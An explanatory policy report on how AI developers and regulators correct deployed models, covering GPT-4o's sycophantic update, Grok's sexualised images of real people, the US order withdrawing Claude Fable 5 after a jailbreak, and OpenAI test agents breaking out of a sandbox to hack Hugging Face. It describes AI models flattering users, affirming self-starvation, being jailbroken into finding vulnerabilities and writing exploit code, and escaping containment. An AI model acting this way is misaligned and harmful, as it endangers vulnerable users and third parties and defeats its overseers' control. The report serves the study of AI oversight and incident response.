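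A developer can also add or tighten a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. If users send ten million requests a day, 1,000 of them dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop 950 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. A stricter setting that catches 99% but wrongly blocks 3% will stop 40 more dangerous requests and about 200,000 more harmless ones.

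The next group of corrections limits who can use the model, how much, or for what. O'Brien and colleagues list more than a dozen, including blocking individual users, capping prompts per hour, ending conversations after a set length and cutting the model off from other software. In February 2023, Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot after it became hostile in long ones.

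A rollback goes further than any of these because it replaces the whole model, but it works only if the developer has kept the earlier version ready to run.

The most drastic correction is a shutdown, which O'Brien and colleagues say can range from taking the model off the market to cutting the power to its computers or destroying the model. In a scenario they imagine, attackers use a leaked model to write jailbreaks faster than another company can fix its filters. That company withdraws its own model from everyone, even trusted customers, because the attackers could hijack those customers' accounts.

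Their 2023 list has no entry for changing the system prompt and covers returning to an earlier version only in passing. OpenAI relied on those two steps in April 2025.

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

- In preparation, the developer lists what could go wrong, sets the thresholds for acting and decides who can give the order.
- In monitoring, staff collect data on how the model behaves and pass worrying cases to those decision-makers.
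- In execution, they apply the correction, tell customers and regulators, and move critical customers to a substitute.
- In recovery, they repair the model, restore the service and review what happened.

Detection time depends largely on monitoring, and containment time depends on how well the response is carried out. Good preparation shortens both. AI companies had promised little in this area. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* examined the voluntary commitments that leading developers made in July 2023 and found gaps in monitoring released models and responding to incidents.

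### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version praised users and agreed with them far too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users soon complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about going hungry, and it supplied them.

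OpenAI monitored feedback for two days and decided on Sunday 27 April that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night its staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours because they did not want to destabilise the service.

The prompt change could not have fully fixed the problem. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI had changed the model's parameters as well as its instructions, so the model still had a tendency to flatter.

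OpenAI took about three days to detect the problem and less than two more to contain it fully, though it partly reduced the problem within hours of deciding to act. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update in 78 minutes, but a crashed computer is much easier to notice than a chatbot that is too agreeable, and some people enjoy being flattered. The delay still mattered because so many people used ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. If one in 10,000 of them had asked about a risky personal decision that weekend, 50,000 people would have consulted a model inclined to encourage them.

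### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can do this. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer wins 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

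OpenAI had tested the update in four ways before releasing it. Automated tests of subjects such as maths, coding and personality gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy. Safety tests could block a release, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users, and sycophancy affected ordinary users. Staff who tried the model by hand thought it felt slightly off. A small group of ChatGPT users also tried it and seemed to like it.

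That last test was poorly suited to detecting this fault because it relied on users' approval, which the new training signal had also rewarded. OpenAI's managers went with the numbers despite their testers' unease, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2023 that small updates to released models could bring new risks if developers did not assess them first. OpenAI assessed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. It reserved its most extensive tests, for dangers such as biological weapons, for potentially more capable models, and those tests would not have caught flattery anyway.

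In its first account, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much reliance on short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. It disclosed them three days later in a second account. Both accounts come from OpenAI itself, but a company has little reason to invent a warning that it ignored. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block future releases.

Neither account mentions a regulator, and the rollback was complete before any agency could realistically have opened an inquiry. Government responses came later and mostly concerned chatbots in general. In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI, xAI and five other companies to explain how they check that companion chatbots do not harm children. In December a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI and other developers asking for safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" answers. Neither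 step required changes to GPT-4o. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, published after the rollback but before those steps, identified areas that might need more scrutiny or oversight.

### What withdrawal costs

The April rollback was easy for OpenAI because the version it withdrew was only days old. Withdrawing GPT-4o itself was much harder. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5, and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Users protested, some because they had organised their work around GPT-4o and others because they had come to treat it as a companion and found its replacement cold. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and the company did so within a week.

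OpenAI had not withdrawn the model for safety reasons, and users might accept a safety withdrawal more readily. But the protest shows how quickly a company can give way when customers object. The users most attached to an agreeable model may also be the most affected by its flattery, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to whether a withdrawal is wise.

O'Brien and colleagues expected the pressure against withdrawal to grow as more people came to depend on a model. They noted that Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that posted abuse, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a scientific model that made things up, after three days. Neither had been available long enough for much to depend on it. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for nearly 15 months by August 2025, so its case supports their prediction.

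They concentrated on businesses that build products on a model and could lose service when it is withdrawn. But in August OpenAI kept GPT-4o available to those businesses, and the protest came from individuals using ChatGPT.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, this time with two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though with ChatGPT's audience that could mean hundreds of thousands of people. A long transition makes withdrawal easier, but a developer facing a dangerous fault cannot wait six months for its customers to move.

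### Grok and the photographs of real people

In late 2025 users of X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. A request took only a few words, and the resulting images could spread on the same network.

Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, most of them women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, for a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

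That figure is hard to interpret because legal definitions differ. Australia's online safety regulator said the examples involving children it had reviewed did not meet the country's legal threshold for child sexual abuse material, according to The Jakarta Post's *Elon Musk's Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualized AI deepfakes* (2026). The regulator was still investigating, and an image below that threshold can seriously harm the child it shows.

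Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until that Friday to explain how it was protecting British users (Ofcom, 2026). By then or soon afterwards, India's IT ministry had ordered X to stop Grok from generating obscene content, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had told X to keep all its documents about Grok (both reported in Storyboard18's *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery*).

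The table gives the main events that followed.

| Date in January 2026 | Governments and regulators | xAI and X |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom contacts X | |
| Around 9 | Ofcom's deadline expires | X and xAI reply to Ofcom; xAI limits image requests to Grok on X to paying subscribers |
| 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok | |
| 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok | |
| 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X | |
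| 13 | Malaysia's communications regulator says it plans legal action against X | |
| 14 | California's attorney general announces an investigation into xAI | Hours later, X announces measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of real people |
| 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation | |

xAI's known restrictions all came after official pressure had begun. The limit to paying subscribers came about four days after Ofcom's first contact, and the broader one after two national blocks and two new investigations.

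It is harder to say which official prompted X's restrictions. Storyboard18's *X restricts Grok's image edits after backlash over sexualised AI content* stresses that X acted hours after California's announcement. But DW reported that before X's announcement, the European Commission had taken note of "additional measures" against sexualised images and said it would assess them, so X had probably decided on them earlier. Child-protection groups and the press were also pressing the company, and the sequence of events does not distinguish their influence from that of governments.

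### Whether the restrictions worked

Limiting the feature to paying subscribers was a weak correction. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping access for a list of approved users when a developer has to restrict everyone else. xAI in effect approved anyone who paid. This reduced the number of people who could make the images and linked each remaining user to a payment, but subscribers could still use the feature.

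The measures of 14 January were much stronger on paper, because they restricted what Grok would produce rather than who could request images. But Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people, including when users said the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. CNA does not report how often the safeguards failed.

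People could also use Grok outside X, through its own app and website. In January, xAI blocked images of real people in revealing clothing there too. Ofcom claimed some of the credit in October, saying the change came "following engagement with Ofcom". But it also acknowledged that it had no power to investigate how the separate service created illegal images, because of gaps in how the UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots. Even so, a company already under investigation for one service has good reason to cooperate over another.

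Later restrictions applied only in Britain. By October the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped people with British internet addresses from using Grok's image generator for pornography and barred companion chatbots such as "Ani" from sexually explicit conversations with British users. Restrictions by country are quick to add, but users can get around them with software that disguises their location. Such restrictions also cannot stop somebody abroad from making an image of a person in Britain.

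Restricting Grok did not remove the pictures already online. In India, X deleted thousands of posts and hundreds of accounts after the government complained. But people could have saved the images before then and posted them elsewhere, so there is no clear point at which the harm to the victims is repaired.

### What governments could do about Grok

*Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) describes the two countries as the first to block Grok. Indonesia did so 16 days after the start of the AI Forensics sample, relying on its existing laws against pornography. It did not need to prove a case against xAI before cutting off access, and the block was a stronger measure than any the company had chosen.

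A national block removes the whole chatbot from one country, including its harmless uses, but users elsewhere can still make images of that country's citizens. Both governments described their blocks as temporary and lifted them within weeks.

Ofcom, Britain's regulator, had strong powers but a slow procedure for using them. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, but first it must gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and give the company a chance to respond. It can also ask a court to order internet providers to block a site. Lorna Woods, a professor of internet law, told the BBC that Ofcom could seek such an order immediately, but only in "rare circumstances", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*.

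Nine months after opening its investigation, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December, more than ten months after it began. Both bodies have to build cases that can survive a court challenge. But if their formal decisions had been the only way to stop Grok, the feature could have run unchanged for most of a year.

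Ofcom's quickest contribution was its first letter, in which it asked X a specific question with a four-day deadline but made no immediate threat. X replied on time. The letter was more like CISA's advice during Log4Shell than an emergency order, except that Ofcom could punish a company that failed to comply with its legal duties.

On 2 December 2026 the EU began banning AI systems that create sexual or intimate images of people without their consent. HuffPost Greece's *Ευρωπαϊκή Ένωση* (2026) attributes the ban directly to the Grok scandal. The rule time, measured from 25 December 2025, was just over 11 months, which is unusually short compared with the four years and nine months for the EU's reporting duty on software flaws. Lawmakers could move quickly because the EU was already amending its AI Act for other reasons.

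Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such tools off their services. The ban therefore covers the tools' makers and also the shops and search engines that distribute them.

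Vergnolle doubts that new rules were the main need. The EU's Digital Services Act already required X to assess and reduce the risks of its service, yet X's three annual risk reports never mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk. Her argument is strong on enforcement, since a company that can leave its own chatbot out of a risk report can avoid most of the duties that depend on that report. But the Digital Services Act covers large platforms, and the new law also covers the makers of small "nudification" apps that no platform owns.

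Britain was also tightening its rules. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

### Similar tools, different willingness

OpenAI and xAI could each change their models' instructions, filter the models' output and restrict features for all users at once. The feature that caused the Grok scandal was new, so xAI could have switched it off and returned to the service it had offered a few weeks earlier.

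The difficulty of noticing the problem cannot explain much of xAI's delay either. Grok's pictures appeared publicly on a network xAI owned, where outside researchers could count them. OpenAI had to recognise a change of tone across millions of private conversations, and it did so in about three days.

Short staffing may explain some of the delay. Internal documents reported by The Washington Post suggest that the Grok safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while outside estimates put Grok's audience at tens of millions a month. A team that small could hardly do the preparation and monitoring that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. But xAI chose the team's size, and its engineers built a stricter filter once the pressure rose.

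The companies differed mainly in what they wanted from their products. OpenAI had set out to make a balanced assistant, and GPT-4o's flattery embarrassed it. xAI had promoted a "spicy mode" for generating images, and Vergnolle argues that its safeguards were missing "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". During Ofcom's investigation, Musk accused the British government of wanting to suppress free speech, according to PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026). He may sincerely believe that, but it does not explain why xAI kept selling subscribers access to the feature after regulators had complained.

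OpenAI's quick rollback is weaker evidence of good character than it appears, because the company lost almost nothing by undoing a three-day-old update. When a withdrawal did upset its customers in August, OpenAI promised within about a day to reverse it. xAI would have lost a popular feature by acting early, but under official pressure, keeping the feature also hurt the company.

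## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

In June 2026, US officials took about one day to force Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, a hosted model it had released that week. Anthropic thought the danger was minor but complied the same evening. By comparison, regulators pressed xAI for nine days before it announced a less drastic measure, limits on what Grok would draw.

### From release to restoration

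On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws. Fable 5 was available to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had the strongest safeguards the company had ever put on a model, including safety classifiers meant to stop ordinary users from using its hacking abilities.

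Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. It called the administration on Thursday night, and at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

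The table gives the sequence in Washington time. The 1 pm call comes from a source at Anthropic.

| Date | Event | Time since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | |
| 11 June, night | Amazon calls officials | 2 days |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models | Less than a day |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department | 4 hours 21 minutes |
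| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 | About 4 hours 40 minutes |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again | 14 days |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models | 4 days |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | 1 day |

The controls lasted 18 days. Customers had Fable 5 for less than four days and then lost it for about 19.

Detection took about two days from the release and containment about one, although Anthropic disputes that there was any harm to contain. Commerce moved quickly because it claimed a power it already had. In the warning-time formula, *p* was close to zero and *u* was about a day.

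### A letter in place of a rule

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export rules, can send such a letter to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. BIS does not have to publish a draft or answer public comments, the work that Dickinson blames for slow rulemaking. It also did not consult other departments. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need the sign-off that the State, Defense and Energy departments give to licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026).

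Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and relied on two existing provisions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes both. One is a section of a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick gave that risk as his reason, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

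It is doubtful that these provisions cover a chatbot, because a Fable 5 user sends text to a data centre and gets text back while the model stays where it is. Commerce treated that exchange as an export. American law can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the order covered even a French engineer working at Anthropic.

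BIS had previously taken a different view, publishing opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests its sponsors thought BIS lacked it.

Commerce's best reply relies on distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If the answers carry some of the technology abroad, access resembles an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled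 engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it.

The order's breadth is also hard to justify. The military intelligence provision concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick required a licence for every foreign national, including citizens of close allies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide.

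This case gives some support to the strong form of the claim, because officials applied an existing law to a new technology within a day. But Anthropic chose to comply. A more combative company might have kept the model running and asked a judge to suspend the letter, which would have forced the government to defend a legal theory that its own published opinions contradict.

### Two accounts of the same Friday

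Officials and Anthropic agree that the government asked the company on 12 June to withdraw the model, and that the company did not do so until the letter came. They disagree about how much warning the company had and how serious the jailbreak was.

David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave the government's version on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of the post. Sacks says there that he is giving what he believes to be true after conversations with people inside and outside government, so part of his account may be second-hand.

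Other officials supported him, telling Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking for cooperation and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned Amodei that he was making a bad decision. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both the officials' account and that of a source familiar with Anthropic, who said the company had heard nothing about a national security threat before officials gave it 90 minutes. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and met no objection.

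In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that it had received only verbal evidence. But it had obtained Amazon's report and asked an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, to review it. An unnamed source told Axios that choosing her may have helped provoke the order, because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat". If that is right, Anthropic had the report before the letter and knew roughly what worried officials. Her politics would also be a poor reason for the order, since they had no bearing on the model's safety.

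Anthropic says Amazon's jailbreak technique produced only routine defensive work. Anthropic tested eight other models and reports that all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. It also says several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities.

Sacks worried less about those vulnerabilities than about the barrier between the public and Mythos 5. He argued that a bypass can hardly be minor if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon. His worry had some basis, because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. The disagreement is therefore about whether a small gap in the safeguards means that larger ones exist. Anthropic's evidence against this is that its staff and outsiders spent thousands of hours testing without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one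 that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the company also says that somebody will probably find one eventually.

Each side had reasons to describe events in its own favor. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and admitting that its safeguards had failed would have hurt it. The administration had been in conflict with the company since February, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models after a dispute over military contracts. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label the company is challenging in court. Sacks denied that these disputes were connected to the order.

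Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Such a suspicion would fit the legal ground Lutnick chose, but no evidence for it is public.

### Objections from security researchers

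Moussouris, a former member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line" with the research report. She said that the researchers had asked the model the sort of questions software defenders ask, and that defenders need models that answer them.

Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter asking Commerce to rescind the controls. About 100 security professionals signed it, including staff at Google, Nvidia and Adobe. Their main argument was that Mythos-class models are very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" (Kahn, 2026). Other American models and a Chinese one, Kimi, could review code similarly, so removing Fable 5 would deprive defenders of a tool while leaving attackers with plenty of alternatives.

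These critics are more independent than Anthropic, although the company had brought in Moussouris and many of the signatories use AI models in their work. Their argument is strong if the government was worried only about what Amazon had demonstrated. It is weaker against Sacks's worry that other prompts might give access to more of Mythos 5's abilities, because Anthropic itself said those abilities were not available elsewhere.

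Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two tests a government could apply. It could restrict a model only if the model adds materially to what an adversary can already do, or restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is on the market. Anthropic and the open letter rely on the first test. Hoefer thinks the second is more defensible than its critics admit, since a government cannot recall an ability once it has spread, though that test would cover nearly every advanced model. Commerce never said which test it was using.

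Some observers thought that Anthropic had invited the order by publicising how dangerous its models were. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a post by the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps advertising its product as a weapon, a government will eventually believe it.

### Why Americans lost access too

The government needed Anthropic to turn off Fable 5. Lutnick sent a letter, and Anthropic's staff disabled the model on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled. That took under five hours, less time than Cloudflare needed to write its first Log4Shell rule, and it cut off every customer at once. The same letter would have done much less to stop a model that people had already downloaded.

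The order barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on. SpaceXAI could restrict Grok's British users by internet address, but an address shows a person's approximate location, not their nationality. Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. To keep serving Americans, it would have needed proof of citizenship or lawful residence from each user, so it cut off everyone.

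*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose for the company. That is possible, since a total shutdown attracts more sympathy than a partial restriction. But if the company had tried to serve only some customers on a few hours' notice, any mistake could have broken export law.

Export law also shaped the remedy, because it gave Commerce authority over who could receive the model, while the officials' complaint was about how well its safeguards worked. An order to block one kind of request until Anthropic had improved its classifier would have fit the complaint better and left most customers unaffected. Commerce got the safeguards changed only by taking the whole model offline and then negotiating.

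Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Commerce could single out these organisations because Mythos 5 had a short list of known customers. They included operators of critical infrastructure, and had gone two weeks without a defensive tool because of a weakness in a different version.

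The order also affected users outside the United States. Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI with electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Foreign customers had no say in the decision, and there was no American court order or published rule for them to consult.

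Customers could still use Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so for most of them the shutdown worked like a rollback. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so few people could have come to depend on it as they had on GPT-4o.

### A classifier that blocks more of everything

Anthropic repaired Fable 5 by training a new safety classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest Fable 5 may provide some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Opus 4.8, the older model.

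The 99% figure applies to one technique and does not cover jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried the technique 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic also monitors usage for patterns of misuse, which should make 100 attempts hard to hide.

The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already designed Fable 5's classifiers to err on the side of blocking. It calls this extra caution a safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only tasks that are probably harmless. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique got only into this margin, and the new classifier in effect extends it.

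Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the weakness and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is accurate, she seems to have been wrong about the fix. She seems to have been at least partly right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic has not said how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so nobody outside the company can judge whether the fix was worth the extra blocking.

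Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which had just shut down Anthropic's product, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", though CAISI may have judged them less favourably. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that officials had treated as inadequate on 12 June.

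Lutnick ended the controls with another letter, in which he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. The government therefore obtained commitments about future models as well as a repair to an existing one.

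### How to score a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the crisis on the lack of an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, it began drafting a common scale with four criteria:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
- *Breadth* is the number of different offensive tasks for which the same technique works.
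- *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

Anthropic's outline does not include a method for combining the four scores, and the method affects how serious a jailbreak looks. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 10, and a simple, well-publicised jailbreak that adds little to existing tools scores 1, 2, 8 and 9. Adding the scores gives 20 out of 40, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives 144 out of 10,000, which looks trivial. Multiplying makes more sense if an easy jailbreak is harmless when it unlocks nothing new, but then one mistaken low score can hide a real danger.

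Capability gain is the criterion most open to such mistakes. Scoring it requires knowing what every other model can do, which Anthropic and the government disagreed about in June. A developer also has an interest in giving jailbreaks of its own models low scores, so the scale would be more useful if an outside body such as CAISI assigned them.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids, Anthropic promises to begin temporary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock, and has invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues urged developers to decide their thresholds for action in advance. The proposal is a step towards that, but a voluntary scale would not bind officials or settle what a company should do when they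 disagree with its score.

### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected to how Commerce had acted, though few said that the government should never restrict a model. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick for his legal authority, his technical evidence, the review process and the conditions for restoring the models, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). They also wanted to know whether Anthropic's competitors should expect the same treatment, according to Duncan's *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (2026).

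At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm The Wall Street Journal's report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had warned the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he named CAISI as the part of the department responsible for such work. The letter came less than a day after Amazon's call, so any evaluation prompted by the call must have been brief.

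Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler replied that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

In August a group of Democratic senators called the administration's approach unpredictable. According to CyberScoop, they thought it had overstepped with Anthropic and then been too passive a month later, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), senators accepted that the security concerns may have been real but objected that Commerce and Anthropic had negotiated for 18 days out of public view.

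Their objection is fair, but it does not show that a slower process would have been better on 12 June. An emergency order often has to come before its explanation. But Commerce could have used the next 18 days to publish its reasons and the conditions for lifting the order.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the request behind its delay

On 26 June, two weeks after the Fable 5 order, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says it did this at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the long-term default.

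Some reports made this sound like an order. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* relays The Information's account that officials would approve access customer by customer, and that Lutnick warned Sam Altman not to go ahead until more agencies had signed off. Engadget also used the word "permission" in its headline, *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*.

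The White House denied that its permission was needed. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that Trump's executive order of 2 June bars mandatory licensing of AI models. The order asks developers to voluntarily show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI has also described a request, and neither side has mentioned a letter like the one Anthropic received, so the limits on GPT-5.6 were legally a request.

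But OpenAI had just seen the same department shut down a competitor's model. In June an administration official had told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. That is hard to reconcile with the White House's later statement. Kessler said in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary process. OpenAI, which was planning to sell shares, had good reason to treat the request as nearly compulsory.

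CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive". He still objected to officials choosing the customers. Unlike the Fable 5 shutdown, the delay did not take a model away from existing users.

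## The Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

On 11 July 2026, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, AI agents that the company was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools to work through a long task on its own. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The company took nine days to learn what they had done.

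Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6, with its safeguards reduced for the test. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. The White House's voluntary pre-release checks would probably not have covered that model.

### Hugging Face stops the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report puts the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told Reuters that the intrusion continued until Monday 13 July, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*. Hugging Face therefore took between 44 and 67 hours to notice the agents and shut them out.

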